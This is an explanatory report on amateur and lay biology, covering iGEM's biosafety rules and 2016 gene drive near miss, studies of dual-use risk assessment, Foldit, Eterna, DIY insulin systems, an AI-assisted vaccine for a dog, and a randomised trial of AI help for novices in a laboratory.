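iGEM also rewards teams for thinking about consequences. It doesn't ration its medals, so a team earns one by meeting the criteria, whatever other teams do. For silver, students have to explain how they decided that their work was "responsible and good for the world", which iGEM calls human practices. For gold, they must do impressive work for three special prizes of their choice. One of these requires them to show that they changed the project because of what they learned from outsiders or their own research. Judges also expect teams to anticipate how someone might misuse their techniques, however remote the possibility.

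iGEM gives awards for safety. In 2025 the University of Calgary's team won the Safety and Security Award for a project on a DNA sensor that detects a virus. The team had used Canada's national biosafety standard to plan extensive precautions. In 2016 iGEM commended Arizona State's team for a paper on how to assess risk in context.

These incentives go further than the codes of ethics in community labs, which members get no reward for following. They also favour teams that write well, because judges base much of their assessment on a website and a video, followed by a 25-minute session with the students. A careful team that explains itself poorly could miss credit that a team with a polished account of responsibility earns. Publishing the forms and lab notes helps a little, because judges can compare what students promised with what they recorded.

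### The 2016 gene drive project

A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads by being inherited more often than usual. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a carrier of an effective drive passes it to nearly all of them. Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a population carry a perfect drive, mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm. An ordinary gene would stay at around 1%. With a drive, the share of copies without it is squared each generation, so it falls from 99% to about 8% in eight generations (0.99 to the power of 256). Researchers hope to use gene drives to control disease-carrying mosquitoes, but an accidental release could alter a wild population in several countries at once.

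iGEM's safety committee discussed gene drives in September 2015 and assumed it had several years to write a policy. It had 11 months from the publication of a key demonstration in yeast. At the October 2016 Jamboree, a team from the University of Minnesota turned up to present an attempt at a gene drive, and only then did the organisers realise what the students had been doing.

The students had worked in yeast, using a drive meant to turn the cells red and a second "recovery" drive meant to turn them back. They wrote in their abstract that they had created both. Millett and colleagues say that some components worked but that the team never had a functional drive. Nobody had concealed the work, and the project's title included the words "gene drives". The students wanted a recovery drive because they had considered the environmental and ethical risks.

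The team had completed its safety form, and a certified professional had reviewed it without raising a concern. Reviewers were looking for dangerous pathogens, parts taken from them, exotic species and anything under export control, and the project involved none of these. The university's biosafety office had no reporting requirement for gene drives and didn't know about the project. In mid-2016 many professionals had probably never heard of the technique.

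iGEM's reviewer and the university's biosafety office were therefore much weaker protection together than they looked. Suppose each of them misses one risky project in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about one in 100. If they share a blind spot, both will miss one in ten, and the extra check adds nothing.

Committee members discussed the work at length with the students, who admitted they hadn't expected so much scrutiny. Millett and colleagues mention no penalty. Leading gene drive researchers told the press that they didn't consider the project dangerous, but iGEM still counts it as a near miss. That seems right, because iGEM's screening would have let a more dangerous drive through too.

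The committee drafted a policy during the Jamboree and released it publicly in February 2017, after leading gene drive researchers reviewed it. It worked quickly because several members were already in similar discussions elsewhere and knew whom to call. Teams may not work on gene drives unless the committee grants an exception. To get one, they must show that the project is safe, follow published laboratory safeguards and order DNA only from suppliers that screen it. They and their faculty adviser must also join a call with outside experts, including an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator.

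Three teams in 2017 and three in 2018 declared that they were working on gene drives, but the committee reviewed the projects and found that none of them was. Some teams were inserting genes at random places in the genome, which doesn't produce a drive, and others were using cells that can't pass genes to offspring. In response, the committee clarified its definition and updated the policy in May 2019. No team had declared a gene drive under the new definition by the time Millett and colleagues wrote their account, published in 2022.

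All six declarations were false alarms, and the one real attempt had gone undeclared. The false alarms caused little disruption, because a worried team got a review and could carry on. The later lack of declarations is harder to interpret. Students may have understood the clearer definition, or the paperwork may have put them off the subject, as Millett and colleagues suggest. Since iGEM relies heavily on teams to declare such work, the lack of declarations alone can't rule out a project that nobody recognised.

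The organisers mainly learned that they had focused too narrowly on pathogens and invasive species. They now try to define a gene drive by what it does instead of by the tools used to make it, so that the rule doesn't go out of date. Such a definition is hard to word. While writing the case study, Millett and colleagues noticed that readers could mistake the examples in the 2019 definition for a complete list, so they added "not limited to".

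Millett and colleagues also warn against depending on a few specialists. iGEM could consult George Church and Kevin Esvelt, who had both built gene drives, but few people have that experience, and any one of them can be wrong. They suggest trying other ways, including machine learning, to decide which projects need an expert's attention. Their description of the failure is unusually frank, but they were assessing their own response, so their favourable view of it deserves some caution.

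### Where students and experts disagree about risk

Self-declaration depends on students recognising a risk. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 49 recent iGEM participants and 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four projects from past competitions. The projects used insects to deliver crop-protecting viruses, expanded the genetic code, made a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and engineered bacteria to produce psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. Both groups read a short anonymised summary based on each team's safety form and answered questions adapted from a US government guide. They then rated the risk of misuse from 1 to 5 and said which of eight measures they would recommend, from more training to stopping the project.

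The experts disagreed with one another about as much as the students did. On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be "dual use research of concern" ranged from 3% to 100%. The term means research that someone could misapply with little or no modification to cause serious harm.

Two experts chosen at random agreed about 60% of the time on whether to recommend a given measure, which is close to chance. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%. Two people who each picked 30% of the measures at random would agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

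Such disagreement can make a panel's decision depend on who is on it. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project wanted to stop it. If a quarter of all experts would do the same, a five-person panel, the smallest that US policy allows, has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including no one who would stop the project. Greene and colleagues present this as a reason to worry about inconsistent decisions. The calculation is sound, but it rests on only eight people. The true share who would stop the project could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%, which would put the chance of a panel with no such member anywhere from about 85% to under 1%.

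Students were stricter than the experts about these projects. Their average risk rating was 2.93, compared with 2.32 for the experts, and they recommended 3.61 measures per project. Yet 29% of students thought synthetic biologists were generally too cautious, while no expert did. Greene and colleagues suggest that experts may know more about how often projects fail and how much delay each precaution causes. Students rated each project before and after working through the government questions, and their average rating barely changed. Reviewers may be able to use such a form to learn what students think, but filling it in may not change students' views much.

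iGEM and the experts in the study judged the cockroach project differently. The team, from China's Shenzhen University, had built a kill switch to limit the fungus's spread in the environment (biosafety) but hadn't addressed possible misuse (biosecurity). iGEM classed the 2018 project as a near miss and wrote new rules for 2019. The experts, however, gave it their lowest average rating, 1.60, and none of them wanted to stop it. iGEM may have overreacted, or the experts, working from a few pages of summary, may have missed something. Nobody knows the correct rating, so the study can measure agreement but not accuracy.

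The results probably exaggerate how much reviewers disagree in everyday reviewing. The researchers chose debatable projects, and the reviewers worked alone and couldn't question the teams. All the experts came from North America or Europe. The students were judging strangers' work, so they had nothing at stake. A team assessing its own project in June, with a summer of experiments ahead, has a reason to see less risk. The study is therefore decent evidence that students can take risk seriously when asked about it, but little evidence of whether they would report a problem with their own work without being asked.

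### Alumni, start-ups and a missing comparison

More than 75,000 people have taken part in iGEM, and Bao says many of them first encountered synthetic biology there. *From competition to cure*, a paper on iGEM teams' cancer projects, credits the competition with more than 150 start-ups. According to the paper, iGEM works as teaching because students tackle a real problem, hear from people it affects and can turn to their university if they get stuck. iGEM (2020) reports that over $590 million had been raised by June 2019, apparently by companies that came out of teams. One of its examples is PvP Biologics, which grew out of the University of Washington's 2011 team and signed a development agreement with the drug company Takeda.

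Most projects end much earlier. Daumiller and colleagues highlight four from 2024, including an attempt by their local team in Stockholm to make bacteria produce the shimmer used in cosmetics. The students got the bacteria to make more of two relevant enzymes, but hadn't yet shown that this produced more of the shimmering substance, let alone crystals of it. A Greek team from Thessaly wanted to protect olive trees from a fungus, but hadn't yet shown that its engineered microbe worked against the disease. Both teams made respectable progress for one summer, but it would be misleading to count their projects as a new cosmetic or a cure for sick trees.

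The larger difficulty is that students choose to enter, and many teams choose among applicants. Someone who gives up a summer to engineer bacteria might well have become a biologist or founded a company anyway. The alumni total doesn't show what participants would have done without iGEM. Personal accounts have the same weakness. An iGEM blog post about a 2025 policy workshop quotes Marina Maletic, a former participant, who says the competition was "my first real introduction" to the idea that biotechnology can't develop in isolation from society. There is no reason to doubt her, but iGEM had picked the delegates for a workshop on responsible innovation, so her experience may not be typical.

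A university with more suitable applicants than iGEM places could test the educational benefit more fairly by filling some places by lottery, then comparing the careers and laboratory skills of those who got in with those who didn't. The students who missed out would be something like the control group in an uplift trial. Until someone does this, the benefit remains unmeasured, though it is plausible and probably substantial for some students.

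### What would carry over to AI help

iGEM acknowledges that teams use AI in their projects, but a specific rule on AI tools for 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. The 2025 handbook requires teams to list contributions by outside "individuals, groups or institutions", without mentioning software there. School science fairs that follow the *International Rules for Pre-Collegiate Research* do have an AI rule for 2026–27. Students may use AI as a resource if they cite it, but may not have it write their research plan or abstract. The concern is honest authorship and invented references, not biological risk.

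iGEM checks what a team plans to handle, wherever the idea came from, so the lack of an AI rule matters less for safety than one might expect. If a chatbot recommends an organism outside the White List, the students still need a check-in. AI may be a bigger problem for the form itself, because a team could have a chatbot write its risk assessment and submit a fluent answer without thinking about the question. The reviewer would then learn less about what the students understand.

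An AI company has much less information about a request than iGEM has about a project. An iGEM reviewer reads about the whole project, knows which professor is responsible and can spend days asking for more detail. A chatbot usually has only the text of the conversation, and the user expects an answer within seconds. An AI company could use safeguards like supervisors' signatures and the threat of disqualification only where it knows who its users are, as in vetted access programmes.

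The White List is a more promising model for AI companies, which could publish a list of organisms and kinds of work their models will freely help with. A beginner growing yeast would then know in advance what to expect. iGEM can enforce its list because teams work in real laboratories with supervisors, whereas anyone can tell a chatbot that they are working with yeast. Such a list would therefore suit help that is harmless even if the user is lying.

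An AI company could also offer something like iGEM's check-in instead of refusing a request immediately. A user with an unusual but legitimate project might prefer to explain it and wait a day for a human reviewer. iGEM's 430 teams file two forms each, so its reviewers handle roughly 860 forms a season, plus check-ins. A popular chatbot could receive that many borderline requests very quickly, so the company would have to limit the service or pay for a large staff. It would also need reviewers who agree with one another more often than the experts in the 2025 study did.

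Safety classifiers could easily have the same gap as iGEM's screening did in 2016. One trained mainly to recognise dangerous pathogens might block a student who mentions a pathogen for an innocent reason and miss a risky project that involves none. iGEM discovered its gap because the Minnesota students came to the Jamboree and explained their work in person. Most chatbot users never explain their work to the company that runs the chatbot, so the company would have to look for near misses itself.

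## Citizen science and patient-led research: benefits that were measured

The best-measured benefits of lay biology come from two online puzzle games and from people with diabetes who automated their own insulin pumps. This work began years before chatbots could help with biology. Its results are a useful comparison for the AI-assisted projects of 2025 and 2026, which have received far more publicity but much less rigorous testing.

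### Foldit and proteins designed by players

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In the 2000s David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, was predicting these shapes by computer. His team ran short of machines, so it asked volunteers to run the program on their home computers, where a screen saver showed the protein folding. Baker recalls in an interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, that volunteers wrote in to say the computer was doing a poor job and they could do better. He and a computer scientist then turned the program into a game, Foldit. Players pull and twist a protein on screen, and their score rises as the shape becomes more physically plausible. They don't need to know much chemistry because the scoring accounts for it.

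Foldit's most famous result is the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus related to HIV. Crystallographers work out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, but they often need a roughly correct model to start from. For this enzyme, nobody had built one in more than a decade. Foldit players did it in three weeks, as Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues reported in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (2011). A month later, Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues published a more detailed structure in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (2011), with several of Foldit's makers among the co-authors. The X-ray data provided an independent check, because a badly wrong model would not have fitted them. The structure might help drug designers, but it is not itself a treatment for AIDS.

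*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a 2016 contest that showed players' usual skill more fairly than one celebrated puzzle could. Trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic programs all built a model of the same protein from the same kind of data. Once the organisers had removed the floppy parts of the protein, a team of players had the most accurate structure, though the contest covered only that one protein. About 85% of the crystal structures in public databases contain detectable errors, so careful amateurs have plenty to work on. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, a 2025 paper, reports that players have since improved published structures.

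Foldit players later moved from working out the structures of natural proteins to designing new proteins, and Koepnick and colleagues tested their designs in 2019. The players started with a stretched-out chain, folded it into a new shape and chose amino acids to hold it there. According to *Recent advances in de novo protein design*, they produced more than ten million models. Foldit's developers made 146 of the top designs in the laboratory, and 56 of them (38%) folded well. The developers determined the detailed structures of four, which closely matched the players' designs.

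The 38% success rate applies to 146 carefully chosen designs, fewer than one in 68,000 of the models, so it does not show how often players succeed. Even for designs of that quality, a sample of 146 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The rate is still an unusually good measure of lay work, because the developers reported how many designs they tested as well as how many succeeded. The data are also still useful. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, a 2026 paper, uses 70 of the players' designs to check how well current software predicts which proteins will work.

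Foldit players have had a lower yield in drug design. In *Drugit*, a 2025 study, they suggested several thousand small molecules over ten rounds, aiming for one that would attach to a particular human protein. Software and a panel of experts selected candidates, which chemists then made and tested. One attached, in the way its designer had intended. *Drugit* describes this as a proof of concept, which seems about right. A drug would need years of further work, and the study doesn't show whether the same experts would have found a better molecule without the players.

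### Eterna and tests of every kind of entry

Eterna applies the same idea to RNA, a chain that cells use to carry and regulate genetic information. A player starts with a target shape and a string that repeats one of RNA's four letters, then changes letters until the string should fold into that shape (Rowles, 2013, *Power to the people*). Scientists make the players' designs and measure how they behave, so players learn from real experiments as well as from a score.

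In *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches*, a 2022 study, players submitted thousands to tens of thousands of RNA sensors, which change shape in the presence of a particular molecule. The best came close to the physical limit on how well such a sensor can work. This result can't be compared with Foldit's 38%, which is the share of designs that worked, because it describes only the best entries. With tens of thousands of attempts, the best may be excellent even if the typical design is poor. But the quality of the best design matters most to someone who needs one good sensor. *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs* (2025) reports a later set of challenges in which players progressed to designing sensors that respond to several inputs at once.

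Eterna players have also improved professionals' work. In a 2024 study, *Minimization of the E. coli ribosome, aided and optimized by community science*, researchers designed a small RNA to imitate the core of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells. Players then helped improve the design, and the result folded much like the original core. Because both groups shaped the final design, it would be hard to say how much of the credit belongs to each.

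Eterna now also includes designs made by AI. In one round, the developers of *gRNAde*, an AI design program, entered 20 designs for each of ten target shapes, and Stanford University tested them alongside the other participants' entries. The organisers also tested the natural version of each RNA to check that their measurements were sound. In a similar round, organisers could measure beneficial uplift directly by randomly giving some players an AI assistant and testing everyone's designs without knowing who had used it.

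### How people with diabetes automated their insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it. Too little over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. By the early 2010s, a patient could wear a sensor that measured glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivered insulin, but still had to read the sensor and adjust the pump day and night.

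Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, was afraid of sleeping through her glucose sensor's quiet alarm. Lewis and Scott Leibrand first wrote software for louder alerts, then added predictions of her future glucose levels. With Ben West, who had worked out how to send commands to an older insulin pump, they connected the sensor to the pump in December 2014. They published the design the next year as OpenAPS, the Open Artificial Pancreas System. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't approve a commercial system that automatically raised and lowered insulin delivery until September 2016. Other volunteers wrote versions for phones, including Loop for the iPhone.

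In these systems, the sensor sends a new reading about every five minutes, the software estimates glucose levels over the next few hours, and the pump gives a little more or less insulin. The designers of OpenAPS assumed that parts would fail, so they limited how much insulin the software could order and made each change to the background dose expire after half an hour at most. If the phone or computer lost contact, the pump went back to the patient's usual settings.

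Regulators had little power over people who built a device for their own use, since no company was selling it. In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised systems after someone received an insulin overdose from one and needed medical treatment. But it also worked with volunteers who wanted approval. In January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of the community's software that the non-profit Tidepool had developed to medical-device standards. Patients who use the cleared version have a manufacturer that must investigate complaints, while those who build their own system do not.

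For several years the evidence on do-it-yourself automated insulin delivery systems was weak. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* cites an earlier literature search that found six observational studies, two case reports and one anecdotal study. These described better sleep, less worry about problems such as low blood sugar, and more time at healthy glucose levels, but they were small and relied on users' own reports.

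*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 adults and children who started using Loop on their own or with the community's help. The main measure was "time in range", the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. It rose from an average of 67% before Loop to 73% over the next six months, a gain of roughly an hour and a half a day. The study had no control group, and the users' blood sugar was already well controlled, so they were probably more skilled and motivated than most patients. Some of the researchers worked for Tidepool, which had an interest in the result.

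### The CREATE trial

The CREATE trial in New Zealand included the control group that earlier evidence lacked. Burnside, Dana Lewis and colleagues published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022 as *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 97 people, including 48 children aged 7 to 15, to one of two treatments for 24 weeks. Forty-four used the OpenAPS software on a phone, while the other 53 had a pump and a sensor but made most dosing decisions themselves.

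Time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. After adjusting for differences at the start, the estimated benefit was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Participants knew which treatment they had, which could have affected how carefully they looked after themselves, but glucose sensor readings are harder to influence than questionnaire answers.

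Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. Two people using the open-source system withdrew because of connection problems. The trial was too small to estimate the risk of rare accidents precisely. The system's 44 users contributed about 20 person-years, so by the rule of three the rate of severe low blood sugar could have been as high as 15 per 100 users a year. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the system controls glucose better, but only modest evidence that it is safe.

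CREATE also tested the software more than it tested whether people could set it up and run it on their own. A research team set up the participants' equipment and answered their questions, whereas a parent following online instructions may make a mistake that a trial nurse would probably avoid. Lum and colleagues studied people whose situation was much closer to that parent's, but the study was not randomised. Together the studies make a good case that lay developers created something medically valuable and that many people could use it at home.

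The size of the benefit depends on what the open-source system is compared with. CREATE's control group used equipment that patients had to adjust themselves. The open-source system would probably have gained much less than 14 points against a modern commercial system. For the people who built it in 2014, when they could not buy anything comparable, the gain may have been larger than a trial in 2022 could measure.

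### A cancer vaccine for Rosie

The best-known AI-assisted lay project in biology began with a rash on Rosie, a dog owned by Paul Conyngham, an AI consultant in Sydney. He took her to the vet three times before a biopsy in 2024 found mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Surgery, chemotherapy and standard immunotherapy didn't stop it. By June 2025, vets expected her to live another one to six months, according to the University of New South Wales's account, *Paul turns to AI to save his dog from terminal cancer* (2025).

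Conyngham wanted to try a personalised mRNA vaccine, which gives cells temporary instructions to make fragments of a tumour's mutated proteins. The immune system may then learn to attack cells that carry those fragments. Conyngham had no background in biology, but he had more technical experience than most pet owners. According to Fortune (2026), he was an electrical and computing engineer who had co-founded a technology company and been a director of a national data science association.

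Chatbots served mainly as teachers and research assistants. Conyngham used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to study cancer treatments. The chatbots recommended sequencing Rosie's DNA and suggested whom to contact at the university. Business Recorder's *One man, his dog, and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they then helped with the analysis and the ethics paperwork. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, helped with one of the mutated genes.

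Conyngham paid about $3,000 for the sequencing, ran much of the analysis, chose the vaccine's targets and kept two universities interested in the dog's case. In Roberts's *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, Pall Thordarson, director of the university's RNA institute, calls the choice of targets "the really special part of the story" because someone untrained in biology made it.

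Professionals did everything that required a laboratory or a licence. Martin Smith's team sequenced the DNA. Thordarson's team made the mRNA and packaged it in tiny fatty particles, which took less than two months because they had already made hundreds of other mRNA molecules. A vet at the University of Queensland gave the injections. Accounts differ over who analysed the mutations. Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026) credits the university's sequencing centre, which Bioplatforms helps fund. Most likely, the centre listed the mutations and Conyngham picked from the list. It is also unclear how the ethics approval was obtained. Conyngham reportedly spent a long time on an application, but the journalist Liz Highleyman reports that a Queensland scientist already held an approval.

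Rosie received the vaccine in December 2025, together with a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that stops tumours from holding back the immune system. The largest tumour shrank by 75%, and within a month Rosie jumped a fence to chase a rabbit. Other tumours responded less well, and Rosie needed another operation. Haberler's *Yapay zeka desteğiyle Rosie için geliştirilen mRNA aşısı tümörü yüzde 75 küçülttü* (2026) reports that the cancer later returned and vets euthanised Rosie in July 2026.

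### What one dog can show

Rosie lived about 13 months after vets estimated that she had one to six months left. The timing weakens this as evidence for the vaccine, because she had already reached or nearly reached the end of that estimate in December, before the first injection. A dog that died when the vets expected would not have lived to receive the vaccine. The vets may have been too pessimistic, or Rosie's cancer may have grown unusually slowly.

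The shrinking tumour is better evidence that something worked, but the checkpoint inhibitor alone could have shrunk it. Thordarson told reporters that "we don't know for sure" what did. Even if the mRNA helped, the personalised design might not have mattered. Steven Lin, a cancer researcher at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, told Roberts that in the laboratory, mRNA unrelated to a tumour can also make it more vulnerable to checkpoint inhibitors. If that happened with Rosie, the part of the project AI helped with would have contributed nothing to her recovery, although it did persuade scientists to make a vaccine.

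Conyngham's contribution is also hard to check. Nick Semenkovich of the Medical College of Wisconsin pointed out in March that nobody had published the scientific details, so outsiders couldn't tell how much AI had helped or whether the vaccine had worked as designed. Nobody knows how far a determined data scientist would have got without AI, using textbooks, ordinary software and the same university contacts. The case does show that a person without biological training could, with AI, produce a design that specialists were willing to make, which is a real achievement, though a smaller one than curing cancer.

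OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the story "amazing" in a post with 1.3 million views, and a colleague called it a glimpse of the future. The Decoder notes that neither mentioned the lack of evidence that the vaccine had worked. Conyngham has been more careful than some admirers and told reporters that it wasn't a cure, despite having used that word in an earlier television interview.

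In October 2026 the drug companies Merck and Moderna released results from a large human trial of a personalised mRNA vaccine for melanoma, a skin cancer. *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* (Cara, 2026) reports that 82% of vaccinated patients were still free of cancer after two years. Every patient received the same kind of drug that Rosie did, and only some also got the vaccine, so the lower relapse rate among vaccinated patients can be credited to the vaccine. The trial makes it more plausible that Rosie's vaccine helped, but can't show that it did.

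Conyngham has since founded a company, Gamgee, to make such vaccines for other dogs. Gamgee reports in *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026) that dogs are already receiving the vaccine in Australian studies. Thordarson says the aim is to find out whether the approach is safe and whether a clinic can deliver it consistently. Those are sensible first questions, but to learn whether vaccinated dogs live longer, the researchers would also need to follow similar dogs that don't receive the vaccine.

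### Patients who turn to chatbots

More people use AI to investigate their own symptoms than to design a treatment. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Lauren Bannon entered months of symptoms and blood results into the chatbot. It suggested Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, and a blood test for it that her doctors had not ordered. The abnormal result led doctors to scan her thyroid and take a biopsy, which revealed cancer, a diagnosis ChatGPT had not suggested. Bannon believes treatment came in time to stop the cancer from spreading, though nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

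OpenAI had an incentive to publish Bannon's story, but not one about a patient who had needless tests because of a frightening answer from ChatGPT. Suppose 100,000 people with unexplained symptoms consult a chatbot. If it leads to a correct diagnosis for 1% of them, there will be 1,000 success stories. If the rate is only 0.01%, there will still be ten, which is more than enough for a company to publish. A reader who sees one of those stories can't tell which rate is true.

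Studies that begin with a group of patients can also count the people AI fails to help. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reports on one such study of people with long-unexplained illnesses. A study like this is much better evidence about diagnosis than a collection of successes, but researchers ran the model on medical records, so the results may not apply to patients using a chatbot at home.

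Money and connections also separate the best-known cases from ordinary ones. In The Cancer Letter's *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* (2026), the founding chief executive of the software company GitLab describes taking charge of his treatment for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, which few patients could do. Conyngham had useful contacts and also benefited from looser rules. In NTU Singapore's *AI Helped Find a Life-Saving Medicine for a Beloved Dog* (2026), Melissa Fullwood, a biologist in Singapore, explains that vets have more freedom than doctors to try experimental treatments, so success with a pet doesn't carry over directly to people.

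### Hours, discoveries and health

Some researchers estimate the value of volunteer science from the hours people give. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, counted 129,540 hours of work in the first 180 days of seven online projects. At $12 an hour, roughly a student assistant's wage, that work was worth about $1.55 million. Theobald, Ettinger and colleagues (2015), in *Global change and local solutions*, surveyed 388 biodiversity projects and valued their volunteers' time at up to $2.5 billion a year. Yet only 12% of the projects had clearly supplied data for a peer-reviewed article.

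These totals estimate what it would cost to hire the volunteers, not what their work is worth. Few projects would have paid for all those hours. The totals count an hour of careless sorting the same as the hour in which a Foldit player solves a structure, and they leave out the time paid scientists spend designing tasks and checking results. But they also leave out the volunteers' enjoyment and what they learn. Measuring learning would require testing volunteers before and after, preferably with a comparison group. Organisers rarely have a reason to fund this, because a discovery such as a new molecule makes a better paper.

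Health outcomes matter most to patients, and CREATE shows that researchers can measure them properly. Unreported failures also do the most damage in this area. A Foldit design that doesn't fold wastes some laboratory time, but an unsuccessful self-treatment can injure someone, who then has little wish to publicise it. Even professionals hide bad results. *Researcher Faces Investigation for Concealing 6-Year-Old Girl's Death in Gene-Editing Trial* (Cara, 2026) describes a Chinese trial that the girl's family had helped fund with more than $800,000. The lead scientist did not publicly disclose her death, and journalists brought it to light. When someone experiments alone at home, there is no university to investigate a failure, and journalists probably won't ask about it.

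Nearly all the well-documented successes had professional partners. Foldit and Eterna players never handle molecules, and scientists choose the problems and decide what to make. OpenAPS is the main exception because patients designed it themselves, but they relied on commercial sensors and pumps and wrote strict limits into the software. These arrangements also made the work safer. Someone with harmful intentions would gain little from Foldit or Eterna, for example, because players don't choose the puzzles.

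The pattern partly reflects how people measure success. Proving that a protein folds or that a treatment works usually takes a laboratory or a clinic, so a lay project without professionals may have done some good that nobody could confirm. But lay researchers also need partners to make a treatment. After Rosie's story spread, people began asking Smith's team to help their own sick cats, dogs and relatives, which Smith said was hard to do. Chatbots could now help many more owners list possible targets, but the number of laboratories able to make a vaccine had not changed.

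## A trial of AI help for novices in a real laboratory

The lay researchers with the best-documented successes mostly left laboratory work to professionals. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether AI could help novices do such work themselves. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial was the largest public one of its kind, but so few people finished the main sequence of tasks that the results are less conclusive than its size suggests.

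### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults around Boston who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so the group had some knowledge of biology but little laboratory experience. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received hourly pay.

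A random draw assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had the internet alone, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the draw. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Participants had five tasks: measuring very small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus particle and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the "core sequence", which stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked but couldn't ask anyone for technical help. The scientists who judged the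 results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began, so they could not pick whichever result looked best afterwards. However, they lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the work was over, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They made this change before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

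### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded about a fifth less often, a risk ratio of 0.79. (Statisticians use "risk" for the chance of any outcome, including success.)

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The results are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by roughly three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

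The interval is this wide because there were only nine successes. A common approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of a risk ratio is √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m), where a and b are the numbers of successes and n and m are the group sizes. Here it is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65, and almost all of that comes from the 1/4 and the 1/5. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm of the ratio, then converting back, gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.83, close to the published one. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.53 to 1.18. In the trial itself, three more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.38.

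The P value for the comparison is 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well in about 76% of such trials. The result gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. An improvement of 1.4 times would be even harder to detect. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 1,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

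METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, published lessons from a researcher who helped run the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies launched four leading models while it was under way.

Experts had expected a clearer result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. They mainly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, since they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3. The superforecasters came closest on the success rates, at 8% and 16%, but expected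 AI to double them.

### Growing cells and the other single tasks

More people succeeded at single tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more informative. The AI group did better at four of the five.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
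| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus particle | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
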